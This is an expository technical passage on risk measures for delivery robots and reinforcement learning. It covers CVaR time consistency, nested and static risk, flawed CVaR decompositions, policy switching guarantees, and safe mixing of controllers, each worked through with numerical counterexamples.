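A risk measure is time consistent if its rankings never reverse in this way. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) takes its definition from Ruszczyński's 2010 theory of risk in Markov decision processes. Under this definition, if two cost sequences are identical up to some future time, and one is riskier from then on whatever has happened by then, it must also be riskier now. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, call a policy time consistent if its remaining decisions are still optimal at every later stage, given the history up to that stage.

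CVaR fails both tests. The combined controller behaves like controller 2 at x and is safer at y, yet it is riskier when risk is measured from the start. The best plan from the start is to use controller 2 throughout, but a robot that recalculates at y would abandon that plan.

Static risk applies the risk measure once, at the start, to the total loss. Nested risk applies the measure at the last step, treats the result as a loss, and applies the measure again one step earlier. For the combined controller, the later CVaRs are 2 at x and 1.9 at y. Because x and y are equally likely, the worst half is the larger value, so the nested CVaR is 2.

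| Controller | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 throughout | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 at x, 1 at y | 2.425 | 2.0 |
| 1 at x, 2 at y | 2.575 | 2.1 |

Under nested CVaR, the combined controller is no riskier than either of its parts. If the measure is monotone, reducing the risk at y without changing the risk at x cannot raise the risk at the start. The general theorem on switching also relies on monotonicity.

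The nested form guarantees time consistency, and the converse also holds. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) shows that time consistency implies a nested formula, in which present risk rises with later risk. The intuition is that two futures that are equally risky later must be equally risky now, so nothing else about the future can affect the present ranking.

Nested risk can still produce ties. Using controller 2 throughout gives the lowest nested CVaR, 2.0, although controller 1 would be safer at y. Shapiro and Li point out that an optimal policy may not be time consistent when the measures used at each step are not strictly monotone, that is, when a loss can fall in some outcomes without reducing the risk. A designer who works backwards and picks the safest action in every state avoids this problem.

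Static and nested risk are the same for the expected loss and the worst case. According to Shapiro and Li, these are the only two coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and can be split into later measures of the same kind. Entropic risk, which is not coherent, can also be split this way because it is the logarithm of an expectation, and expectations can be taken one step at a time. This works only if $\theta$ stays constant and the losses are not discounted, because discounting later losses has the same effect as reducing $\theta$ for them.

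### What a nested risk means

Ruszczyński's remedy is to replace the expectation in the risk-to-go recursion with a one-step risk measure. According to *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012), he showed how dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can then find an optimal policy over a finite horizon. The robot's state needs no extra variables.

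However, the value of a nested risk measure is hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) and *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) both point out. Suppose a robot passes ten doors, each of which independently delays it by a minute with probability one half. The static CVaR over the worst half of runs is 6.23 minutes. The nested CVaR is 10 minutes, because it treats the worst half of outcomes at each door as a certain delay, even though only one run in 1,024 is that slow.

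For the combined controller, nested CVaR is 2.0 and static CVaR is 2.425, so nested CVaR is not always the more cautious of the two. A limit on one therefore doesn't enforce the same limit on the other. For example, a regulator's limit on the average loss over the worst 5% of deliveries is a static limit, so a nested calculation at the same 5% doesn't show that the robot complies.

The choice of one-step measures also needs justification. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) says its authors' earlier construction of risk measures for Markov processes "appeared somewhat arbitrary", and instead derives the structure from a new consistency condition.

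Time consistency alone is a weak requirement if the designer can choose the later measures freely. Shapiro and Li start with a policy and construct measures that make it time consistent, and they acknowledge that these measures depend on the chosen policy. They say that no other policy may be "uniformly better", but their formal assumption compares only immediate costs. It therefore excludes a policy that always incurs a slightly higher immediate cost to prevent a large loss later, as many safety precautions do.

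### Tossing a coin between equally safe options

In the example, chance decides whether the robot reaches x or y. A policy that chooses at random has a similar effect. Suppose the robot tosses a coin between a certain loss of 2 and controller 2's gamble, both of which have a CVaR of 2. It then loses 4 with probability 0.125, 2 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, so its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.125 \times 4 + 0.375 \times 2}{0.5} = 2.5.$$

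The threshold formula for CVaR explains the increase. When the options are scored separately, each can use the threshold that gives it the lowest score. That threshold is 2 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble, and each option then scores 2. The coin toss has to use one threshold for both. With a threshold of 2, the certain loss scores 2 and the gamble scores 3, for an average of 2.5. With a threshold of 0, the scores are 4 and 2, for an average of 3.

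Shapiro and Li state the general property that CVaR is concave in the probabilities. The CVaR of a random choice between policies is therefore at least the weighted average of their CVaRs, so choosing at random can't bring the CVaR below that of the safest policy. This does not contradict subadditivity, which concerns adding two losses in the same run. If the robot incurred half of each loss in every run, its CVaR would be 2.

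Both options satisfy a CVaR limit of 2, but choosing between them by coin toss may not. Alternating between Stop-start and Smooth driving worked earlier because the limits there applied to averages. Under nested CVaR, the risk is 2 if the designer models the toss as a separate step, but 2.5 if the toss is part of the same step as the loss.

### Recording the loss so far

To limit static CVaR, a designer can fix the threshold in its formula and minimise an expectation, as the spectral-risk algorithm does. The robot's state must then include the loss so far, because with a threshold of 4, a robot that has lost 3 can lose only 1 more before it exceeds the threshold. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits this idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed that policies need only a record of past costs, not the whole history.

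In the two-branch example, no loss occurs before x or y, so only the threshold matters. The best threshold is 0. With this threshold, the expected excess at y is 1.9 under controller 1 and 1 under controller 2, so the robot keeps to controller 2 and achieves the static optimum of 2.0.

The extra state does not remove the reversal. Controller 2 is still riskier when measured from y over the worst half, and the robot uses it anyway because the original plan requires it. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) calls this precommitment. It also cites a result by Godin (2016) that, under technical conditions, the static plan is time consistent if the tail fraction changes over time. At y, for example, the robot would prefer controller 2 with any fraction above about 53%. The right sequence of fractions is hard to derive, so the paper compares precommitment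 with nested CVaR instead.

Precommitment seems acceptable for a delivery robot, because its specification usually covers whole runs and a program can keep to a plan. It is harder to defend if a human supervisor takes over at y, sees a controller with lower risk from there, and has to be told not to use it.

The accumulated loss is usually a continuous number, so adding it to the state turns even a three-state problem into one with infinitely many states. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) adds that the standard method gives the learning algorithm information about CVaR only at the end of a run. The paper's own method spreads this information over the steps but still has to discretise the accumulated loss. The state doesn't need to include this variable if each run has only one reward or loss, as when deciding when to sell an asset, and *CVaR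 Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) uses this fact.

The same approach works for other risk measures. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, record the accumulated cost and search over an additional variable that serves as the threshold. The measures they cover include variance, which isn't monotone, so a method that makes the optimisation consistent over time can still prefer a controller that never does better than another.

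If the designer cares about the worst violation in a run instead of the total, the robot can record the largest violation so far. After a violation of 0.5, another of 0.3 leaves the recorded value at 0.5. Chapman and colleagues prove that tracking this extra variable is enough to minimise the CVaR of the maximum cost, under continuity and boundedness assumptions. They test the method on a simulated stormwater system with two state variables, and acknowledge that the extra variable limits the size of problem the method can handle.

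### Tracking the risk level instead

Accumulated loss can grow without a fixed bound, so researchers looked for a more convenient variable to add to the state. One candidate was the tail fraction itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. This method uses the earlier reading of CVaR as the largest expected loss over a set of altered probabilities. If an imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of next state $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, then

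$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(Z \mid s').$$

No multiplier may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. For the combined controller, the adversary picks multipliers of 0.5 for x and 1.5 for y. The tail fractions become 0.25 and 0.75, as in the explanation of the reversal, and the formula again gives 2.425.

This decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy. A well-known algorithm by Chow and colleagues (2015) also used it to search for the best policy, and many later papers built on their work. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this search can fail however finely the algorithm divides the range of tail fractions. In the true problem, the designer picks a policy and the adversary then picks the multipliers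 that make that policy look worst. The algorithm reverses this order by picking the best action in each state after the adversary has chosen the multipliers. Methods that record the accumulated loss don't have this fault.

The two-branch example shows the error. With the order reversed, the adversary's best multipliers are about 0.952 for x and 1.048 for y, and the tail fractions are 0.476 and 0.524. The algorithm computes a CVaR of 1.995, which no policy can achieve. It picks controller 1 at y, and the two controllers tie at x. Depending on how it breaks the tie, the policy it returns has a true CVaR of 2.1 or 2.425, while using controller 2 throughout achieves 2.0.

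Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when this happens. They consider policies that choose actions based on the current state and tail fraction, and they call the difference between the algorithm's value and the true CVaR the evaluation gap. They prove that, in terms of losses, the algorithm's value is never higher than the true CVaR, so any gap makes the policy look safer than it is.

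The gap is zero exactly when one can assign a tail fraction to every point of every run so that the fractions

- reproduce the adversary's worst case for whole runs,
- follow the rule for multipliers at each step, and
- lead the policy to take the actions it actually took.

In the counterexample from Hau and colleagues, the starting fraction is 0.5. The algorithm keeps it at 0.5 when the run reaches state $s_1$, where the policy takes action $a_2$. But with that action, the runs through $s_1$ make up the worst half of all runs, so the correct fraction there is 1. At a fraction of 1, the policy would have taken $a_1$ instead, and no assignment can satisfy all the conditions.

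If a policy ignores the tail fraction, its actions can't conflict with the assignment, so the evaluation is exact. The error probably went unnoticed for years because, as Hau and colleagues suggest, the method does work for evaluating a policy.

Godbout and Durand prove that a single policy cannot, in general, be optimal for every starting fraction. In the same counterexample, three starting fractions lead to the same state and tail fraction but require three different actions. The possibility of a single optimal policy had been one attraction of the decomposition, because it would have let an operator adjust a robot's caution without retraining it.

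| Starting tail fraction | Tail fraction at $s_1$ | Best action at $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $a_2$ |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | $a_3$ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | $a_1$ |

A policy that depends only on the state and the current fraction must treat these cases the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out a policy that also takes its starting fraction as an input, since that would be enough to determine which action to take. But such a policy amounts to a separate policy for each starting fraction, and Godbout and Durand recommend training separate policies for the levels of risk that matter.

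### Switches that preserve an optimal CVaR

Differences among the good outcomes don't affect CVaR, so a robot following a CVaR-optimal policy can sometimes switch to another policy partway through a run and keep the same CVaR. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can do so if the total cost of the run, including the cost already incurred, is guaranteed not to exceed the original policy's VaR.

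The threshold formula gives a short proof. Let $t$ be the original policy's VaR, which minimises the formula for that policy, so the original score at $t$ is the old CVaR. The runs in which the robot switches now have no excess over $t$, and the others are unchanged, so the score at $t$ cannot rise. The new CVaR is at most the new score at $t$, so it is at most the old CVaR. It can't be lower, because the original policy was optimal. Only this last step uses optimality, so a switch of this kind never raises the CVaR of any policy.

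The condition rules out the harmful switch in the two-branch example. Controller 2 has a VaR of 0 over the worst half, and switching to controller 1 at y would incur a cost of 1.9.

Rigter and colleagues use this freedom to reduce the average cost. For each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to the worst possible cost after that action, and allows the action only if the total stays within the VaR. Among the allowed actions, it picks those with the lowest expected cost. In one test, a simulated shop decides how much stock to buy, and the methods aim for the best CVaR over the worst 2% of runs.

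| Method | Average profit | Average profit in the worst 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise CVaR only | 114 | 14 |
| Minimise CVaR, then switch | 150 | 13 |
| Maximise average profit | 164 | −16 |

The small difference between the first two methods in the worst 2% is within the sampling error of 20,000 runs. Switching has no such benefit in a betting game with the same 2% tail, where the best policy is never to bet.

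The algorithm finds its initial policy with the decomposition of Chow and colleagues, so that policy's CVaR may not be optimal. The switching argument still holds in that case, provided the VaR is correct. Rigter and colleagues estimate the VaR by simulation, and if the estimate is too high, the algorithm can allow a switch that raises the CVaR.

### When a probability limit makes training oscillate

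The probability of failure is an expectation, so its rankings don't reverse as CVaR's do. Limiting this probability can still cause a related problem during training. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example in which a robot moves between two ordinary states, a goal and a failure state. In the first state, the robot chooses left, towards failure, or right, towards the second state. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the other direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first.

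The reward is −1 per step, so the robot prefers left, which ends the run sooner. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85.

| Action now | Action on later visits | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0.82 |
| Left | Left | 0.89 |
| Right | Left | 0.73 |
| Right | Right | 0.59 |

Suppose the current policy always goes right. The action risk of left is the probability of failure after going left once and then following the current policy. This is 0.82, so left appears to meet the limit and the algorithm switches to it. But the new policy goes left on every visit, and its failure probability is 0.89, which exceeds the limit. The algorithm switches back to right, left appears acceptable again, and the cycle never ends.

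A robot that remembered whether it had already gone left could go left once and stay within the limit. A robot that chose at random could also go left some of the time. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki want a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain, and they want the limit to apply in every state.

Their remedy is to keep every constraint the algorithm has encountered. Once left has failed the test, the algorithm never allows it again, so the policy settles on right. But a bad estimate early in training could then permanently ban a good action. They therefore apply the constraints over increasing horizons instead of successive training rounds, and an action must satisfy all of them. The first constraint limits the probability of failure within one step, which doesn't depend on later actions. The next limits it within two steps, using the policy found for one step, and so on.

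In the example, the limit on failure probability is 0.85. The action "left" stays within it at one step (0.70) and three steps (0.847) but exceeds it at five steps (0.878). The set of allowed actions is finite and can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. The final policy has a failure probability of 0.59, far below the limit, so the robot gives up some reward that the limit would have allowed.

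In a larger grid world with a cliff, the ordinary method kept changing its policy for a wide range of limits around 0.8 and classified some unsafe policies as safe. The new method had neither problem. According to the paper, the estimates that the new method carries from one horizon to the next "typically" overstate the risk, but there is no proof that they always do. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, and the final policy's constraints cover only a finite number of steps.

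## When switching between controllers cannot raise risk

A robot can switch between controllers without raising its risk if, in every state, it follows the controller with the lowest risk-to-go from that state. With this method, called policy switching, the robot's risk-to-go from any starting state is no higher than the lowest among the controllers from that state. In *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching*, Chang credits this result to a 2004 paper by Chang, Givan and Chong.

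Suppose the delivery robot leaves a lobby and is equally likely to enter the east or the west corridor. Controller 1 has a risk-to-go of 0 in the east corridor and 4 in the west, and controller 2 has the reverse. Without discounting, each has a risk of 2 from the lobby. A robot that switches by the rule uses controller 1 in the east and controller 2 in the west, so its risk is 0. The theorem guarantees only that the risk is at most 2, and no tighter guarantee holds in general, because the two controllers might be identical.

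### The proof

Call the controllers to be combined the parts. Let $J^i$ be the risk-to-go of part $i$, let $M(s) = \min_i J^i(s)$, and let $\sigma$ be the switching controller. As before, $T_\pi$ applies the risk recursion of policy $\pi$ once. If $i$ is the part that $\sigma$ follows in state $s$, then

$$(T_\sigma M)(s) = (T_i M)(s) \le (T_i J^i)(s) = J^i(s) = M(s).$$

The reasons, from left to right, are:

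1. In state $s$, the switching controller does exactly what part $i$ does.
2. $M$ is at most $J^i$ in every state, and the recursion is monotone.
3. $J^i$ solves part $i$'s own recursion.
4. Part $i$ has the lowest risk-to-go in $s$.

So $T_\sigma M \le M$ in every state. Following the current state's best part for one step and then the next state's best part forever is no riskier than following the current state's best part forever.

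The inequality $T_\sigma M \le M$ covers only one switch. To cover them all, we apply $T_\sigma$ to both sides repeatedly. By monotonicity, $T_\sigma^2 M \le T_\sigma M \le M$, and after $n$ rounds $T_\sigma^n M \le M$. With a discount factor below 1, repeatedly applying $T_\sigma$ to any starting guess converges to the controller's true risk-to-go $J^\sigma$, so $J^\sigma \le M$.

The probability of ever failing has no discount, and the last step of this argument breaks down. A guess of 1 in every state solves the recursion for any controller, however safe, so the starting guess now matters. The remedy is to start from zero. Since $0 \le M$, monotonicity gives

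$$T_\sigma^n 0 \le T_\sigma^n M \le M.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of failing within $n-1$ steps, which rises toward the probability of ever failing as $n$ grows. Since it never exceeds $M$, the probability of ever failing doesn't either. Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control*, use the corresponding lemma for nonnegative undiscounted costs. Their dynamics are deterministic, but the argument above also works when transitions are random.

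Counting up from zero does not work for the failure of never arriving, because that failure cannot occur within a finite number of steps. Suppose controller 1 drives from room x to room y and then to the goal, while controller 2 drives from y to x and then to the goal. Both controllers always arrive, so both have zero risk of never arriving from either room. A robot that breaks the ties by following controller 1 in x and controller 2 in y goes back and forth forever. A small penalty per step prevents this, because the robot then chooses the controller that goes straight to the goal.

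### What the conditions exclude

The controllers' risks must be computed with the same recursion, including the same per-step risk, transition probabilities and discount factor. Suppose one team evaluates its controller with $\gamma = 0.8$ and another uses $\gamma = 0.99$. A certain collision ten steps away scores 0.11 under the first team's discount factor, while a 20% chance of a collision now scores 0.20 under the second's, so a robot that picks the lower score chooses the certain collision.

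The inequality requires only that the measure inside the recursion be monotone, so it holds for nested CVaR as well as for expectations. It doesn't hold for static CVaR, which has no such recursion on the original states and rose after the switch in the two-branch example.

The proof also assumes the risks-to-go are exact. Upper bounds can replace them if each bound $U_i$ satisfies $T_i U_i \le U_i$. The equality in the third step then becomes $\le$, and the switching controller's risk is at most the lowest bound. Li and colleagues use functions with a similar property when exact costs are hard to compute. They also allow infinite costs, so the risk can include a hard constraint. If any component controller can satisfy the constraint at finite cost from the current state, the combined controller's cost is also finite, so it never breaks the constraint.

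Finally, the robot must compare the parts again in each state, although safety from the start requires slightly less. The robot may keep its current part after another becomes safer, which avoids constant switching, as long as it only switches to a part whose risk-to-go in the current state is no higher than that of the part it is leaving. Its risk is then at most that of the part it is using, though not necessarily the lowest available. The proof is the same, except that the state also records the current part.

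### Choosing the safest action

Policy switching never takes an action that no part would take. A robot can search more widely by comparing every action available to it. One version picks the action with the lowest action risk under any part:

$$\sigma(s) \in \arg\min_a \min_i Q^i(s,a).$$

This is generalized policy improvement, written for risk instead of reward. Parallel rollout, the other method in Chang's paper, picks the action that minimises

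$$h(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_i J^i(s').$$

Generalized policy improvement and parallel rollout take the minimum over controllers at different points. Generalized policy improvement evaluates an action as if the robot will follow a single controller afterwards, whatever happens, while parallel rollout lets the choice of controller depend on the next state.

The guarantee holds for both. Suppose generalized policy improvement chooses action $a$ because of part $j$, and let $i$ be the part with the lowest risk-to-go in $s$. Then

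$$(T_\sigma M)(s) \le Q^j(s,a) \le J^i(s) = M(s).$$

The first inequality comes from replacing $M$ with the larger $J^j$. The second holds because part $i$'s own action was among the candidates. If part $i$ chooses at random, its risk-to-go is an average of action risks, which can't be below the smallest of them. For parallel rollout, the chosen action minimises the one-step value of $M$, so that value is no higher than it would be under part $i$'s action, and the switching proof then applies. In both cases $T_\sigma M \le M$, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

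The method can lower risk even with only one part. If that part is the three-state robot's policy of always driving fast, the method chooses to drive slowly in Cool because doing so has the lower action risk. It makes the same choice on every visit, so the robot's risk in Cool falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

A wider search doesn't always produce a safer controller than plain switching, though. Suppose the robot in the earlier example can also hand its parcel to a porter in the lobby, at a cost that is always 1.

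- Generalized policy improvement compares 1 with a risk of 2 for driving on, and uses the porter.
- Parallel rollout knows that it can pick the right controller in either corridor. It compares 1 with 0 and drives on.
- If the porter stands one state before the lobby, parallel rollout also uses him. It looks one step ahead, sees $M = 2$ for the lobby, and misses the switch that comes later.

Policy switching never considers the porter and ends with a risk of 0. All three methods keep their promise of at most 2.

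Li and colleagues prove that where the minimum is taken makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic, because there is only one next state. They also run each part's search several steps ahead on its own processor, then take the first action of the best plan. With enough processors, computing the guarantee against several parts takes no longer than computing it against one.

Chang's motivation was scheduling, where engineers already have rules of thumb such as "earliest deadline first", each of which may be close to optimal in some states. He points out that policy switching has a practical advantage because it needs only each controller's risk in the current state, which a robot can estimate by simulation. Parallel rollout also needs the transition probabilities.

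### Entropic risk over a finite run

For an undiscounted run of fixed length, entropic risk satisfies

$$J(s) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\theta\,(h + J(s'))}\Big],$$

where $h$ is the loss of the current step and the states also record how many steps remain. Because entropic risk is monotone, so is this recursion, and the switching proof carries over.

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021) prove this for generalized policy improvement in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*. They use the entropic utility of reward, which is the same measure with the sign reversed. The controllers they switch between are policies trained for other tasks in the same environment. The theorem holds however these policies were trained, provided they are evaluated correctly in the new task.

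Comparing the parts correctly includes using the right risk measure. Suppose one part always loses 1, and another loses 10 with probability 0.09 and nothing otherwise. The second has the lower mean loss, 0.9, but its entropic risk at $\theta = 1$ is 7.59, compared with 1 for the first. A robot that compares means chooses the second part, and the theorem's guarantee then covers only mean loss.

Gimelfarb and colleagues found this problem in a grid with two kinds of trap. They trained one policy with a penalty of 20 for either kind and another with no penalties, then set a new task that penalized only the first kind. The combined controller produced the best risk-averse route when it compared the policies by entropic utility, but not when it compared them by expected reward, even though each policy was optimal for its own task.

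The practical algorithm estimates entropic utility from the mean and variance. This approximation isn't monotone, so the guarantee holds only up to the approximation error.

### A flaw in the long-run version

Chang (2009), in *A Short Note on Combining Multiple Policies in Risk-Sensitive Exponential Average Reward*, claims the same result for entropic risk per step over an infinite run, but the claim is false as stated.

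If a policy runs for a long time, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta \times \text{total loss}}]$ eventually grows by a constant factor $\lambda$ at each step, and the long-run risk per step is $\log\lambda/\theta$. Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities multiplied by $e^{\theta \times \text{loss}}$. The corresponding eigenvector measures how dangerous each state is relative to a reference state. Chang assumes that, after some number of steps, every state is reachable from every other under every policy. His method takes the lowest eigenvector value across the policies in each state and uses these values to choose the action that looks best one step ahead.

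The following counterexample has two states and $\theta = \log 2$, so a loss of 1 doubles the exponential. State 1 has no loss and leads to either state with equal probability. State 2 is the reference state and has three actions.

| Action in state 2 | Loss | Chance of moving to state 1 | Growth factor if always used | Score in the combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.925 |
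| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.65 |

Suppose the parts are "always A" and "always B". Their eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (0.25, 1), so the componentwise minimum is (0.25, 1). Action C scores $2 \times (0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.65$, the lowest of the three actions, so the combined controller chooses it. "Always A" never incurs a loss, but the combined controller has a long-run risk of $\log_2 1.31 = 0.39$ per step.

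The proof is wrong where it replaces the largest growth factor among the parts with the smallest, because it multiplies both by negative numbers, which reverses the inequality. With that step corrected, the argument shows only that the combined controller is no riskier than the riskiest part. For a single part, this is enough and agrees with the older result by Howard and Matheson that the note was meant to extend.

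The mistake is to compare numbers measured from different zero points. State 1 looks safe under B only because state 2 is so dangerous under B. A designer who wants the lowest long-run risk should compare the controllers' growth factors and use the better controller.

### Switching against an opponent

Other drivers and visitors react to the robot, so a designer may want a guarantee against the worst of several possible reactions. The obvious extension of policy switching is minimax switching. At every step, the player simulates each of its policies against each of the opponent's and follows the one with the best worst-case result. King, Fern and Hostetler show in *On Adversarial Policy Switching with Experiments in Real-time Strategy Games* that this method does not provide the guarantee.

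In their counterexample, if both sides keep to their choices, policy 1 has a cost of −1 against either opponent policy, and policy 2 has a cost of 0. The player starts with policy 1. One step later, policy 1 would have a cost of $c+1$ if the opponent changed its strategy, while policy 2 would have a cost of $c$ either way. So the player switches to policy 2 and incurs $c$, which can be any positive number, even though the opponent was never going to change its strategy.

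The third step of the switching proof fails because the worst case over opponents who never change strategy doesn't satisfy a step-by-step recursion. The worst opponent can differ from state to state. The theorem still holds if the designer defines risk-to-go as the worst case over opponents who may change their move in every state, since this risk-to-go satisfies a monotone recursion. In the counterexample, it gives both policies a risk of $c+1$ from the start, which is above the switching player's cost of $c$. However, the risk that this guarantee allows may be much higher than that of a fixed policy against a fixed opponent.

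King and colleagues propose another method, monotone switching. When the player chooses a policy, it records that policy's worst-case cost, and it later switches only if another policy's worst-case cost is lower than the recorded one. They state a theorem that, with exact simulations, this method never does worse than the best fixed policy against any opponent policy in the given set. The theorem holds in games where nothing is random, because the recorded cost still applies at every later step, but it fails when transitions are random, a case they also claim it covers.

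Suppose chance leads to x or y with equal probability, whatever the players do.

| Policies | Cost at x | Cost at y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 against opponent 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy 1 against opponent 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy 2 against either opponent | 4 | 10 |

Policy 1 has an expected cost of 5 against either opponent, so the player chooses it and remembers 5. At x, policy 2 has a worst case of 4, so the player switches. At y, no policy has a worst case below 5, so the player stays with policy 1. Against opponent 1, the expected cost is now $(4 + 10)/2 = 7$. It rose because the player treated the remembered 5, which was an average over x and y, as a guarantee at each of them.

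In the strategy game Wargus, King and colleagues gave each side the same nine hand-written policies. With a perfect simulator, both switching methods had much better worst cases than any fixed policy on both maps tested. In the real game, terrain affected battles in ways the simulator ignored, and monotone switching had a worse worst-case score than the best fixed policy on both maps.

### Tossing a coin and averaging the steering

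Engineers also combine controllers by choosing between them at random or averaging their commands. Suppose a trolley stands in the middle of the corridor, two steps ahead of the robot. At each step the robot moves forward and steers one unit left or right. It crashes if its sideways position is 0 when it reaches the trolley. The left controller steers −1 twice and passes at −2, while the right controller steers +1 twice and passes at +2.

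| Way of combining | Sideways position at the trolley | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk-to-go at each step | −2 or +2 | 0 |
| One coin toss at the start | −2 or +2 | 0 |
| A coin toss at each step | −2, 0 or +2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two commands | 0 | 1 |

At the start, both controllers have zero risk, so the robot may follow either. After one step to the left, the left controller still has zero risk, but the right controller would steer back into the trolley and has a risk of 1. A robot that compares the risks again at this point continues left. If a timer instead switched the robot from the left controller to the right after the first step, the robot would crash every time, even though both controllers were safe at the start.

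Averaging the two controllers' action *probabilities* is the same as tossing a coin at each step to choose which controller acts. This does not raise risk if the toss only breaks ties between controllers with the lowest risk. More generally, the proof holds for any random choice that satisfies $T_\sigma M \le M$. A single toss at the start gives the average of the controllers' expected risks, so it is no riskier than the worse controller but usually riskier than the better one.

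### When averaging is safe

Averaging commands is safe if the dynamics are linear in the action and the safe states form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose that

$$s' = f(s) + B(s)\,a + w,$$

where $w$ is a disturbance that doesn't depend on the action. Let $K$ be a convex set of safe states, and suppose that from every state in $K$ each of two controllers keeps the next state in $K$, whatever the disturbance. If they choose $a_1$ and $a_2$, the action $\varphi a_1 + (1-\varphi)a_2$, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, leads to

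$$\varphi\,\big[f(s)+B(s)a_1+w\big] + (1-\varphi)\,\big[f(s)+B(s)a_2+w\big].$$

Both bracketed terms are in $K$, so this point on the line segment between them is too. The next step therefore starts in $K$, and the same argument applies, even if $\varphi$ changes at every step.

The robot in the corridor satisfies the first condition, since its new sideways position is the old one plus the steering, but not the second, because the safe positions at the trolley lie on either side of a gap. Each controller must also be safe from every state in $K$, not just along its own route, because the averaged controller visits states that neither would reach alone.

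If each of two controllers leaves $K$ at the next step with probability at most $\epsilon$, their average leaves with probability at most $2\epsilon$, because any disturbance that pushes the average out also pushes out at least one of the two. With Gaussian noise the bound stays at $\epsilon$, because the actions that keep the next state in a convex set with at least a given probability also form a convex set.

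*Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) takes a weighted average of a safe controller and one that reinforcement learning has trained purely for performance, which need not be safe. At each step, the method applies the learned action alone if the next state will stay in a convex safe set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise it mixes in the smallest share of the safe action that raises the probability to that level.

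For example, suppose the mean next position must be at most 0.9 to leave room for noise. The learned action would lead to 1.3 and the safe action to 0.5. The share $\varphi$ of the safe action must satisfy $1.3 - 0.8\varphi \le 0.9$, or $\varphi \ge 0.5$, so the robot uses half of each action. Because of convexity, every larger share is also safe, and the search over one number is easy.

Learning the safe controller from recorded data does not require identifying the whole system, but the mixing step still requires an estimate of how actions affect the next state. The formula for its noise margin is conservative. For a 10% risk on one constraint, it requires three standard deviations, whereas 1.28 would be enough for Gaussian noise with a known variance.

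In a simulated system with two state variables, they ran each controller 100 times.

| Controller | Expected cost | Runs that stayed within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no safety constraint | 136,270 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 137,360 | 100 |
| Mixture | 136,520 | 100 |

The mixture avoids about three quarters of the safe controller's extra cost. If all of 100 independent runs succeed, the failure rate could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

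The theory guarantees less than the results in the table might suggest. Esmaeili and colleagues treat a probability of $1-\epsilon$ of being in the set at the next step as if it applied at every later time, although a system that has left the set may not return. At the 10% risk level used in their simulations, the one-step condition guarantees only a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance of staying inside for twenty steps. The good results are probably due more to small noise and wide margins than to this condition.

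### Regular and emergency controllers that act together

Some machines run two controllers at once instead of switching between them. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) combines a regular controller, which minimises the average cost of the task, with an emergency controller, which is meant to keep the system in a set of safe states. The next state depends on both actions.

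They measure safety by a survival rate $\Lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states. The rows of this matrix may sum to less than 1, because some transitions leave the safe set. The probability of remaining safe for $n$ steps eventually shrinks in proportion to $\Lambda^n$. With $\Lambda = 0.999$, for example, the system leaves the safe set at a long-run rate of 0.1% per step. In the systems they consider, every controller with $\Lambda$ below 1 eventually fails with probability 1, so $\Lambda$ can rank these controllers when the probability of ever failing can't.

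The emergency controller maximises $\Lambda$ against the worst regular controller, so its protection holds whatever the regular controller does. The regular controller minimises its cost in a modified process that describes how the system behaves in runs that stay safe indefinitely. It therefore incurs no penalty for actions that lead out of the safe set, and only the emergency controller guards against them.

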